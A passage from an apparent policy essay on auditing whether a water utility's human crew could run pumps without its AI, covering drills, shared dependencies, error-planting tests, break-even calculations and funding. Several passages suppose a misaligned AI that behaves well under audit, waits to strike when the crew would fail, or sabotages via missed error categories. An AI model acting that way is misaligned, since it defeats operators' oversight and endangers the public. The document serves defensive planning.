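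The isolation advice is about hackers, but it also applies to a utility whose AI runs in a distant data centre. Cutting the outside networks would cut off the AI too, so a utility that could last three months in isolation could last three months without its AI. Isolation would help much less if the AI ran on a server inside a pumping station, because the AI would still be connected to the pumps.

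### The minimum service

An audit needs a specific pass mark, and "the crew can take over" is too vague. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its international partners, in a guide to isolating vital systems, tell operators to identify their critical customers first, then set a target in physical units, such as megawatts or millions of gallons a day.

Suppose the imaginary utility normally delivers 60 million litres a day. Its managers decide that 36 million would keep the hospital, the fire hydrants and household taps supplied at lower pressure, and that eleven of the twenty stations can deliver this. A shift of six people can look after those eleven. (All these figures are invented.)

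The number of people needed then depends on the length of the outage. Two twelve-hour shifts a day, with six people on each, take 84 person-shifts a week. The twelve crew members would each have to work every day, which they might manage for a week. Over three months, each person could perhaps work four shifts a week, so the utility would need 21 people. It therefore has a fallback for a week but not for three months, and its list of certified staff doesn't show the difference.

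Traditional automation is an alternative to hiring nine more people. CISA's guidance allows an AI-run process to fall back on it as well as on manual work. A simple example is a float switch that starts a pump when the reservoir drops. If float switches let three people do the work of six, eleven people would be enough for three months. The auditor would still have to check that nobody had set the switch levels from the AI's records.

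### Who or what wrote each document?

To list what the crew shares with the AI, the auditor can go through the manual and write down everything the crew needs for each step, such as a reading, a tool, a permission or a phone number. Sorting these items by coupling factor (hardware, operation and environment) makes gaps easier to see. For example, an auditor who lists forty hardware items and two operational ones has probably looked only at the equipment.

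Documents need a longer entry than equipment does. For each one, the auditor notes who or what wrote it, which records it was based on, who checked it, and what they checked it against. If those records came from another document, the auditor has to trace that one too. The trail should end at something physical, such as the plate on a pump. If it ends at the AI, the auditor adds the document to the list of shared items.

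An engineer's name on the cover of a fallback procedure proves little about its independence, because the engineer may have signed a draft that the AI wrote. The auditor can ask the engineer to explain, without notes, where a few of the numbers came from. An engineer who read a pressure limit off the pump, for example, will probably remember doing so.

Some shared dependencies never appear in a manual. The Australian Signals Directorate's 2026 guide names several services that control systems often borrow from office networks, including login, digital certificates, storage and clock synchronization. After a network outage, a control panel's clock might drift until, days later, the panel rejects an operator's password. A short test would not reveal this problem. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, a notice for water companies, recommends finding and removing such dependencies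 before they undermine an isolation plan.

Equipment that nobody bought as AI can also contain it. CISA says some control devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. It advises operators to ask vendors where the AI is and to keep the ability to turn it off. Without that information from vendors, the utility's inventory might omit some of its AI.

The finished list can be long, so it helps to know which items matter most. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) studies groups of AI or human reviewers who vote on risky actions, and counts the smallest number of faults that could reach enough reviewers to approve a bad action. If two reviewers must both agree, and they consult different services that read the same database, one fault is enough, even though it seems to take two. The utility can likewise count how many separate faults it would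 take to stop both the AI and the crew, and begin with the items that could stop both on their own.

He and Yu prove that recognising a new shared cause can lower this count but never raise it. A thorough audit will therefore tend to give a worse result than a hasty one. Managers should expect the score to fall in the first year or two, and they shouldn't judge an auditor by how good the fallback looks.

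### A defence for each shared item

Besides diversity and staggering, engineers use barriers, which keep one cause of failure from reaching both safeguards. The table gives invented examples, with evidence an auditor could accept for each.

| Shared item | Defence | What the utility does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure limits in the manual | Diversity | An engineer copies each limit from the pump | Dated photographs of the plates |
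| Answer key for the crew's exam | Diversity | An operator from another utility writes it | The operator's notes and sources |
| Control of the valves | Barrier | The key on the panel blocks the AI's commands | A command sent during a drill has no effect |
| Drill dates | Barrier | Someone draws them by lot and keeps them on paper | No trace of the next date in systems the AI reads |
| Updates to the control panels | Staggering | Half the stations wait two weeks | Installation dates read from the panels |

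Diversity is the best defence against false beliefs, such as about which way a valve turns. It is also the most expensive, so the utility may want to limit it to the pages and settings that the minimum service requires. Barriers suit causes that act quickly, such as a flood or a bad command.

Staggering updates works only if somebody looks for faults during the delay. If nobody tests the first ten stations after an update, any fault in it will reach the other ten two weeks later.

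Defences can also create problems. A panel key that blocks the AI's commands may also keep the control room from stopping a pump remotely when a pipe bursts. If one trusted engineer copies the limits, writes the exam and draws the drill dates, the crew is exposed to that engineer's misunderstandings instead of the AI's. The auditor should add each new defence to the list and check what it shares with the others.

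### Running the plant without the AI

The disconnection drill tests the auditor's list of dependencies. Any that the auditor missed may show up when the AI, the outside network and the vendor's help are all removed.

The utility can run the test in stages. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a fictitious electricity company that first blocks remote workers, then remote access from its own offices, and then all links between its office and control networks. The company next cuts the less important links to other companies' control systems and finally isolates itself completely. The pump crew could spend a morning with the AI giving advice but no commands, and a later day with the AI off and everything else working.

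Running the drill in stages is safer, but it can't replace the full drill. The Australian guide recommends isolating all vital systems together, because testing only one or a few may miss some dependencies. At the utility, one station's crew could borrow a radio from a neighboring station, but not if all twenty stations needed their radios.

The reservoirs hold about a day's supply, so every tap would keep running through a six-hour drill even if the crew did nothing, and managers might record a success. The drill has to last longer than the stored water, perhaps two days, and observers should judge it by reservoir levels as well as customer complaints.

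Two days without the AI puts customers at real risk. The first full drill should take place in mild weather, with full reservoirs and an agreed water level at which the drill stops. Someone who isn't taking part should decide when to stop it, since a crew that wants to pass may carry on too long. Later drills can start in more ordinary conditions.

In a drill without vendor support, nobody calls the AI company or the firm that installed the panels. The Australian guide warns that in a crisis, operators will compete for vendors, repairers, fuel and chemicals. During the drill, the crew can write down each question it would have asked the vendor. If the crew can't continue without the answer, the fallback has another dependency.

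Observers also need to confirm that the AI is disconnected. The guide recommends checking throughout an isolation period that no connection remains or has been restored, including by trying to reach one network from the other. The utility could have a technician try to start a pump from the AI's network. If the pump starts, the crew has been practising with the AI still connected.

The crew also needs to practise for an AI that is still running but wrong. Scopelliti's *What Happens When AI Becomes Part of the Crisis?* (Business Continuity Institute, October 2026) proposes testing whether people can notice the problem, cut the AI off from its tools, withdraw its permissions, carry on without it, and work out afterwards what it did. The article gives no results from such a test, but the utility could try one cheaply by feeding false reservoir levels to a copy of the control-room display and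 timing how long somebody takes to decide to switch the AI off.

No utility appears to have published the results of a full drill without AI. The hospital that shut down its information system at 2 a.m. tested its backup for only 90 minutes, and that system was ordinary software. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial measured people before, during and after their use of AI, but it took away only one tool and left the rest of the hospital working. For now, a utility that wants to know how its crew would cope without AI has to test them itself.

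### Planted errors and the coincident-failure ratio

A drill tests only part of the manual. To find out how well staff would catch mistakes in the rest, the utility can plant errors and count how many they find. A simple count shows how careful the staff are, but not whether they share the AI's blind spots.

Ghanem proposes a measure of this called the **coincident-failure ratio**, written ρ (the Greek letter rho). It compares how often a checker misses the AI's own errors with how often the same checker misses errors that somebody else planted:

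ρ = (share of the AI's own errors missed) ÷ (share of independently planted errors missed)

In an invented example, staff at the utility miss 20% of the planted errors but 50% of the AI's own errors, so ρ is 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. Suppose 10% of the pages the AI writes contain an error. If the staff's failures were unrelated to the AI's, 10% × 20% = 2% of pages would be wrong and still pass the check. Instead, 10% × 50% = 5% are wrong and still pass, 2.5 times as many.

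A ratio of 1 means that the checker is equally good at spotting the AI's errors and anyone else's. If the ratio is above 1, the checker and the AI tend to fail together. A ratio below 1 means that the checker is especially good at catching the AI's errors, and this negative covariance makes people worth having as a fallback. In the joint-failure formula, the invented figures correspond to a shared fraction of about 0.38.

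The ratio doesn't measure how good the checker is. Staff who miss half of all errors, both planted and the AI's, have a perfect ρ of 1, while excellent staff who miss 2% of planted errors and 5% of the AI's have the same 2.5 as before. A manager who set a target for ρ alone could meet it by hiring worse staff, so the audit should report both miss rates along with the ratio.

People who haven't worked with the AI should plant the test's errors, choosing the kinds the AI makes, such as a wrong limit or a missing step. If they plant spelling mistakes, staff will find nearly all of them and ρ will look misleadingly alarming. Ghanem's protocol also includes pages without errors, because a reviewer could otherwise get a perfect score by marking every page as wrong. The errors should go in numbered review copies that are collected afterwards, never in the manuals in the vans.

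Finding enough of the AI's own errors is harder. The auditor needs mistakes already confirmed against the equipment or a manufacturer's data sheet. If the list contains only mistakes that the staff noticed, it leaves out the ones they can't see, and the estimate of ρ will be too low.

Even a fair test doesn't show why a ratio is high. The AI's errors may be hard for anyone to notice, or the staff may have learned the same mistakes from the AI's course. To find out, the utility could give the same pages to operators from a neighbouring company that doesn't use the AI. If they miss 20% of the planted errors and 25% of the AI's, the problem is mostly what the utility's staff have learned, and retraining might fix it. If they also miss half of the AI's errors, retraining won't help much, and someone will have to check the manual against the equipment.

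For the utility, the table applies Ghanem's six dimensions of sharing first to a second AI assistant that checks the manual and then to a crew member who checks it.

| Dimension | What a second AI could share with the first | What a crew member could share |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the training data | Much of the same public text | The AI's training course |
| Ancestry of the model | The same underlying model | Nothing comparable |
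| Training method and vendor | The same company's habits and tests | An exam that the AI wrote |
| Tools and context | The same plant records and sensors | The same records and sensors |
| Method of checking | Judgement learned from examples | Judgement, unless the person measures something |
| What the check is against | The AI's manual | The AI's manual |

The last row is the easiest to forget. A checker who compares the crew's actions with the manual can't discover that the manual is wrong, even if the checker differs from the AI in every other way.

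Ghanem suggests measuring ρ separately for each kind of fault, because a checker can be independent on one kind and not on another, and repeating the measurements whenever either party changes its model. The proposal is conceptual, with no reported experiment, and Ghanem notes that extending the wider framework to physical systems would need separate work. So nobody yet knows what values of ρ are normal for a pump crew, or what value would be low enough.

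### How many errors are enough?

Small tests give very uncertain ratios. The table uses the same invented miss rates of 20% and 50% and varies only the number of errors of each kind. The last column gives an approximate 95% confidence interval for ρ.

| Errors of each kind | Planted errors missed | AI's own errors missed | 95% interval for ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 0.6 to 10.0 |
| 20 | 4 | 10 | 0.9 to 6.7 |
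| 50 | 10 | 25 | 1.3 to 4.6 |
| 100 | 20 | 50 | 1.6 to 3.9 |
| 200 | 40 | 100 | 1.8 to 3.4 |

Twenty errors of each kind are too few to rule out a fully independent staff. Fifty of each are enough to show some dependence, but not to tell whether it is mild or serious.

A utility may know of only a dozen confirmed errors by its AI, but it can plant as many test errors as it likes. If staff miss six of the dozen confirmed errors and twenty of a hundred planted ones, the interval for the ratio of the two miss rates runs from about 1.3 to 5.0. That is roughly as informative as a test with fifty errors of each kind, and much easier to arrange.

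These intervals assume that each error is a separate piece of evidence. Asking twelve people to look for the same ten errors produces 120 answers, but if one of the ten is nearly invisible, all twelve will miss it. The result then depends heavily on which ten errors the auditor chose. Spreading many different errors among the staff is better than giving everyone the same few.

Ghanem advises measuring each kind of fault separately, which multiplies the work. Six kinds at fifty errors each would need 300 of the AI's own errors, and an AI with 300 known errors would be a more urgent problem than the audit. A utility could instead measure only the two or three kinds that could stop the minimum service, and accept that it knows less about the rest.

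### Budgets against a fixed floor

The last step is to compare the crew's size, practice hours and stock of spare parts with what the minimum service requires, for each year since before the AI was introduced. The figures should come from payroll, training sheets and shelf counts, not from an AI's summary. A few numbers a year for five or ten years can be compared by hand, so there is little reason to use AI.

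For each cut, the reviewer notes who proposed it and whether an AI drafted the case for it, since these facts are often impossible to reconstruct later. CISA recommends logging an AI's actions under an identity separate from those of human and ordinary machine users. The utility could extend this practice to AI advice by having managers keep the AI's original draft with the board's papers.

The floor shouldn't be a sum of money, because inflation would shrink it without anyone deciding to cut it. At 3% inflation, a fixed sum buys about 14% less after five years. The floor also needs slack, because managers under pressure will tend to cut down to it. If 10% of staff are ill or on leave at any time, a utility that needs 21 people available has to employ 24.

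CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate set targets for service and duration but no minimum crew or budget, so each utility has to work out its own. The disconnection drill is the best evidence for setting these minimums. If fifteen people keep the reservoirs full for two days and the observers think they could have continued, managers have a reason to lower the minimum. A forecast that the AI will rarely fail is not a reason to lower it, because the minimum exists for when the AI does fail.

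Ghanem reserves some decisions about automated systems for people, including changing requirements, accepting remaining risk and removing a control. Lowering the floor could involve all three, so whoever approves it should see the drill results first.

### Separate companies with the same model

The utility could hire an outside firm to do the audit. Engineers have long-standing rules for judging such a firm's independence. The best-known standard, IEEE 1012, covers how to verify that a system meets its requirements and suits its purpose, and its current edition recognises three kinds of independence (IEEE, 2025). Broadly, technical independence means that the checkers did not build the system and that they form their own view of it. Managerial independence means that they decide what to examine, and that they report to someone other than the builders. Financial independence means that the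 builders don't control their budget.

Other bodies use the same three tests. For example, JDN, a Malaysian government agency, uses them in its *Definition of IV&V*. A report from the US National Academies calls independence the "most misunderstood" feature of this kind of checking and describes it as freedom to work without interference.

Ghanem argues that two organisations can satisfy all three tests and still share one AI's blind spots. They may license the same model, adapt the same underlying model or train their own models on the same public data. Suppose the utility's auditors have never worked for it, report to its board and have a budget that its managers can't touch, but they check the pump manual by asking the model that wrote it whether the manual contains mistakes. These auditors satisfy all three tests, yet their check could be nearly useless for finding the mistakes that matter.

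On a strict reading of the standard, these auditors don't seem to be technically independent, because they let the AI form their view. If so, Ghanem's point is more about how people apply the standard than about a gap in it. But the utility can't detect the problem from an organisation chart and a set of accounts. It has to ask the firm which models its staff use, and for what.

The older tests are still worth keeping. Ghanem accepts that they suit human reviewers, for whom they were designed. An auditor who never uses AI but reports to the manager who cut the crew is unlikely to write that the crew is too small.

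### What an audit can miss

Auditors find only the dependencies they look for. He and Yu make this explicit by defining resilience relative to a list of possible faults. A group of reviewers can therefore be well protected against bad data but unprotected against a flaw in the model they all use. The utility's audit report should list the faults the auditors checked for beside its conclusions.

If two people list the shared items separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many items both missed. Suppose one finds 20 items, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's items, which suggests that they found about half of all the items, so the total is about 30. Together the two have found 25, so about five are missing. Ecologists use a similar method to count fish. The method assumes that the two people search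 independently. If both trained on the AI's course, they will find the same items and overlook the same ones, and the estimate will be too low.

A misaligned AI might also behave well during the audit. Much of the audit doesn't depend on its behaviour, because a seized valve stays seized whatever the AI does. But handing over the pumps promptly during a drill doesn't show that the AI would do so on a day of its own choosing, so the crew should test the key that blocks its commands and give no credit for its cooperation. The planted-error test should use pages the AI issued before the audit was announced, in case it writes more carefully when it expects an inspection.

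The ratio ρ is also a weak measure against sabotage, because it averages over the AI's accidental mistakes. Suppose staff miss 30% of the AI's wrong pressures and 90% of its missing steps, and wrong pressures are twice as common. Staff then miss 50% of the mistakes overall, but a saboteur who knew the rate for each category would leave out a step and have a 90% chance of success. For deliberate errors, the utility should judge its staff by the category they miss most often. Ghanem also recommends keeping the test errors secret and changing them regularly, since an opponent who learns them can work around them.

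The auditor may use the same AI without thinking, perhaps to draft the checklist or summarise 200 pages of maintenance records. A complete ban would be hard to enforce and would rule out some useful help. He and Yu's result suggests a workable compromise in which the AI may only add items to the auditor's list. A newly recognised shared cause can never make a fallback look more resilient, so these additions can't inflate the result, though hundreds of trivial ones could waste time. The auditor should write the first list without the AI, let it suggest additions, and strike out an item only after a person has gone to look.

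## When is an AI-prepared fallback still worth having?

An audit may find that the AI prepared nearly everything the crew relies on. Redoing that work by hand would cost money that many utilities and emergency offices don't have, and the result could be worse. As with the manual, the AI's work has to be compared with what the organisation would otherwise have, which may be nothing.

### What AI preparation can improve

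AI could redraft the pump manual the day after contractors replace a valve, quiz an operator during a quiet night shift and write a new exercise every week. Small communities have the most to gain, especially since, as Jensen and colleagues note, American federal policy is shifting more of the burden of emergency management to state and local governments.

A current plan can also bring in money, because American local governments need an approved plan for reducing hazards such as floods before they can use some federal assistance programmes. FEMA, which runs these programmes, chose two regions for a pilot that uses generative AI to make the plans easier to write. A town that gets its first approved plan this way meets the requirement even if the plan is mediocre.

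The benefits researchers have measured are mostly in writing exercises. In *Can a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Be Used to Create Mass Casualty*, Navarro, Atkinson and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write ten scenarios in which trauma teams treat many casualties at once. Each scenario took less than a minute to generate and cost about four cents. Two raters gave the drafts a median of 78.5 points out of 100, compared with 94 for two published scenarios. After about 25 minutes of review per scenario, the revised versions also scored 94. The revisions followed the raters' own comments, so a higher second score isn't surprising. The scoring tool also measures how well a scenario is designed as a lesson and doesn't cover how a hospital sorts patients or shares out scarce supplies.

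*AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger saving from a cyber-defence exercise in Singapore. Experts had needed up to 30 person-months to prepare two attack scenarios for three days of training, and an AI system cut the work from months to days. Participants rated the AI's scenarios about as highly as human-written ones for learning, engagement, believability and challenge. The learning ratings show how much people felt they had learned, which may differ from how well they would defend a network.

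AI can also give people feedback while they practise. *Validating GenAI feedback in suicide prevention training* concludes that this feedback could make practice available to people who now miss out because of time, distance or language, but advises caution about letting AI assess trainees on its own.

When AI shortens the preparation of an exercise, the crew still has to spend the same time carrying it out. Suppose a person needs ten days to prepare an exercise and AI reduces this to one. A tabletop exercise that occupies a crew of twelve for half a day then takes seven person-days instead of sixteen, so the utility could hold more than twice as many for the same effort. A two-day live exercise takes 25 person-days instead of 34, which allows only about a third more. AI therefore saves the smallest share of the work on live exercises, which find the most faults. Tabletop exercises also need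 somebody to run them, which *AgentBnB* (2025) names as one reason they are hard to expand where resources are short.

Some cheap ways to run a drill need no AI. *Multi-stakeholder disaster healthcare training as a figurine-based tabletop simulation in coastal Karnataka* describes an Indian exercise in which health workers moved figurines around a table, as an alternative to full-scale drills that poorer places can't afford to hold routinely. A pump crew could do much the same with a street map and some toy vans. If the utility wants AI to write its scenarios, it could use a small model on its own computer. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) suggests this as a way to keep sensitive data in-house, and a local model would also keep the drill plans away from the AI that runs the pumps.

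### Neglect against dependence

An invented example shows when AI preparation is worth its risks. The utility can keep a fully independent fallback that nobody has looked after, which fails 20% of the time when needed. Or it can have an AI-prepared fallback, which fails 5% of the time for its own reasons and also whenever it shares the cause of the AI's failure. By the joint-failure formula, the AI-prepared fallback fails with probability:

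c + (1 − c) × 0.05 = 0.05 + 0.95c

This reaches 0.20 when c is 0.15 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.16. The AI-prepared fallback is better below that value and worse above it. More generally, if the neglected fallback fails with probability n and the AI-prepared one fails on its own with probability q, the break-even value of c is (n − q) ÷ (1 − q). If a town has no fallback, n is 1 and the break-even value is also 1, so any AI-prepared fallback that sometimes works is an improvement.

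The nuclear screening values of 0.05 and 0.10 are below 0.16, but three of the five shared fractions implied by Vicente and Matute's experiments with tissue pictures are above it. These rough guides give the utility no reason to assume that it is safely on either side of 0.16.

Deliberate attacks make AI preparation less attractive. Suppose the shared fraction c is 0.05 for accidents but 1 for attacks, because a misaligned AI would strike only when it knew the crew would fail. If attacks make up a share a of the AI's failures, the average shared fraction is 0.05 + 0.95a. This reaches the break-even value when a is about 0.11, so the utility would be better off with the neglected fallback if more than roughly one failure in nine is an attack.

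### Which assumption matters most?

The 11% figure assumes that the neglected fallback fails as often in an attack as in an accident, and that a joint failure does the same harm in either case. It also assumes that both fallbacks could supply the same amount of water, and it excludes their costs. The table shows how the figure changes when one input is halved or doubled and the others stay the same.

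| Input | Starting value | Break-even share of attacks if halved | If doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected fallback's failure rate | 20% | 0.3% | 34% |
| AI-prepared fallback's own failure rate | 5% | 14% | 6% |
| Shared fraction in accidents | 0.05 | 14% | 6% |
| Shared fraction in attacks | 1 | 24% | Not possible |
| Harm from a joint failure in an attack, relative to an accident | 1 | 20% | 6% |

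The neglected fallback's failure rate matters most. If the utility could halve it to 10%, perhaps with a few practice days and some new batteries, the AI-prepared fallback would lose its advantage even if only about one failure in 300 were caused by an attack. Managers should find out what it would cost to repair the old fallback before they replace it.

A drill can measure that failure rate, but only roughly. If the crew tries all twenty stations and fails at four, the measured rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 44%. If the true rate is at the low end, the neglected fallback would be better even without attacks, but if it is at the high end, the AI-prepared one would be better unless attacks caused more than a third of failures.

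Nobody can measure the share of attacks in the same way. Being 95% confident that the share is below 11% would require 25 failures without an attack. At the earlier 10% annual chance of failure, that would take one utility about 250 years, or fifty utilities pooling their records about five. Even then, an AI that was waiting for a better opportunity would have left a clean record. A joint failure in an attack could also do far more harm than one in an accident, since an attacker might strike many towns on the same day. If it did ten times the harm, the break-even share would fall to about 1.3%.

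The calculation also treats the AI as equally likely to fail whichever fallback the utility keeps. But a polished manual might reassure managers so much that they give the AI more to do or close the old control room. Even a town that started with no fallback could then end up worse off.

Keeping both fallbacks is much better than choosing between them. If attacks make up 10% of failures, the neglected fallback alone fails 20% of the time and the AI-prepared one about 19%. If the utility has both and their failures are independent, both fail together less than 4% of the time. This requires separate people and equipment, so the same twelve operators can't staff both. Few utilities could pay for two full crews, but the independent fallback needs to provide only the minimum that keeps people safe.

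### A small core that AI doesn't prepare

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026), a 100-day volunteer project due to end on 10 December, has tried to identify that minimum for the United States. One of its working groups starts from the principle that the word "critical" means nothing if it applies to everything. CISA lists 55 functions as critical to the nation, and the project picked out nine entries as the most immediately critical to life, including electricity, water, medical care and food.

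Water, restarting the power grid and emergency calls have a strong claim to come first, because hospitals and food suppliers need them too. People also need the authority to shut an AI down. The table gives invented examples of what an independent core might cover.

| Function | What the core must do | What people prepare without AI | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Supply the hospital, fire hydrants and street taps | A few pages for each station, written beside the pumps | Normal pressure everywhere |
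| Restarting power | Start a generator with no outside supply, then reconnect the grid in sections | The order of switching, and radios that work in a blackout | The cheapest mix of generators |
| Emergency calls | Answer calls and send help | Paper maps and a list of radio channels | Automatic sorting of calls |
| Shutting the AI down | Decide to do it, then cut the AI off | A signed page naming the person in charge and two deputies, and a physical switch | Finding out what went wrong |

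The core can be small. The utility's earlier minimum service needed eleven stations and 21 people for a three-month outage. Suppose four stations could supply the hospital, hydrants and street taps, and two people per shift could run them. Two twelve-hour shifts a day would take 28 person-shifts a week, which seven people could cover by working four shifts each, with an eighth in case of illness. Only these eight would need training and exams prepared without the AI, and the AI could still help prepare everyone else.

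The core also needs equipment that its members can restore without outside help. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) advises operators to keep tested offline copies of the settings for vital systems, and to decide which spare parts they need and where to store them. Its priority is to keep critical services running even if other services suffer for a while. But the Directorate (2026) also warns that systems isolated for a long time miss security updates, and that staff who carry files in on portable drives may infect them. Somebody has to maintain the core every year, or it will become the neglected fallback of the break-even example.

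People can't do every job in the core. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) gives the example of balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds, which is far too fast for a person. For these jobs, the core needs simple automatic equipment like the float switches in the reservoirs. Sharma and Pursiainen would put people in command during crises, when somebody has to make political and ethical trade-offs.

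The authority to shut an AI down costs almost nothing, but it may be the least settled part of the fallback. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that lawmakers want "kill switches" although it remains unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The utility can answer these questions with a one-page rule that lets the duty operator block the AI's commands to the pumps whenever reservoir levels fall without an explanation. But the operator will hesitate if nobody can run the pumps afterwards and the hospital would lose its water, so this authority is worth little without the water crew.

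### Who pays for the core?

Most of the core's benefit goes to people who don't own the utility. Suppose the core's eight posts cost £400,000 a year and save the utility an average of £100,000 a year in repairs and fines. They also save residents, businesses and the hospital an average of £2 million a year. A utility that counted only its own money would refuse to fund the posts, although the town would gain five times their cost.

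The core costs about £1.33 per person a year when spread over 300,000 customers. A town of 3,000 that needed the same eight people would pay £133 per person. Small towns therefore need to share a core or get outside money. Those that share should avoid partners with the same AI vendor, because a compromise of that vendor would leave them all needing the crew on the same day.

Some outside help for operators in the United States is shrinking. *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger, 2026) reports that CISA will roll back services that support critical infrastructure. The Institute for Security and Technology calls many small and rural operators "cyber-poor", meaning they lack incentives, information or resources. The institute's own project asks for donations. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 industry report by the OT Cyber Coalition, makes 18 recommendations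 to Congress and the administration, and argues that keeping physical services running should be a central aim of US AI security policy.

AI companies could also pay. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) argues for legal changes that would make them liable for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. The threat of damages might persuade a vendor to help fund its customers' fallbacks. But courts award damages after a disaster, and the core needs wages every month before it. Liability for AI also wouldn't cover a flood that stopped both the AI and the pumps.

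The AI industry has the money. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) puts recent investment in American AI data centres at more than $500 billion. One percent of that would pay for 10,000 crews for a year, if each cost $500,000 (an invented figure). But no mechanism directs those investors' money to a water company's payroll. For a city, the most dependable source is probably a small charge on water bills that the utility can spend only on the crews. Small towns would also need help from taxpayers.

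### Is there time to adapt?

The core would be a waste of money if people could improvise whenever the AI failed. This view has some merit. Sharma and Pursiainen describe resilience as a capacity that can emerge in people and teams under pressure, often through improvisation when the usual structure breaks down. They argue that people are better than AI at interpreting a new situation and rethinking the problem. The Ukrainian crews who restored power by hand in 2015 fit this description well.

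But those crews already knew how to work the switches. Sharma and Pursiainen say that improvisers draw on what they have done before, and they call for substantial investment in simulation, exercises and operator experience. They also warn that stress and too much information impair human judgement. Their argument for improvisation therefore supports keeping people in practice, since a crew that has never turned a valve by hand has much less experience to draw on.

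Over years, societies can also notice a weakness and repair it before the next failure. The US Navy did this when it resumed teaching celestial navigation. AI could speed up such repairs by helping to train new operators, but this would bring back the shared errors that the repairs were supposed to remove.

Others expect dependence on AI to grow faster than people can repair the damage. The Institute for Security and Technology says society took decades to build its dangerous dependencies on connected systems and will have only a fraction of that time to adapt to AI. AI is spreading quickly, and the American Security Project reports that upwards of 90% of US federal workers use it or plan to. Beecher Local's *Coordinated resilience infrastructure is needed in age of AI* (2026) describes a canvass of 386 experts on living with AI. Janna Anderson, one of the two researchers, said the central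 risk the experts described was a gradual loss of human agency rather than a single catastrophe. The canvass was not a scientific sample, and fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, so it may over-represent people who were already worried.

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment published on 3 December 2026, Pendleton and colleagues argue for acting early. They compare AI with the internet. Utilities began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s and are still struggling with its security problems. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would give people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. They therefore want governments and companies to build in safeguards now, before changes become too difficult and expensive, using practices that have reduced the risks of earlier technologies. They also think the current boom gives the industry enough money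 and incentive to pay for them, but only for a limited time.

The timing of a safeguard could greatly affect its cost. Suppose it costs £10,000 per station to keep the manual controls while installing an AI, and £100,000 per station to put them back later. Keeping them is cheaper on average if there is more than a 10% chance that the utility will want them back. A hand-operated valve will also work whichever model runs the pumps, so it is less likely to be wasted when the technology changes than a rule written for this year's models, which might be useless in three years.

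The two sides disagree mainly about how fast the crew loses its skills, which a utility can measure for itself. If the crew still takes over all twenty stations in eight hours in every drill, it is keeping its skills. If the time grows by 20% a year, in about six years it will reach 24 hours, which is roughly how long the reservoirs would last. Since new operators need two years of training, the utility would have to start recruiting by the fourth year. The crew would still be finishing with about seven hours to spare that year, so the board could easily decide to wait.
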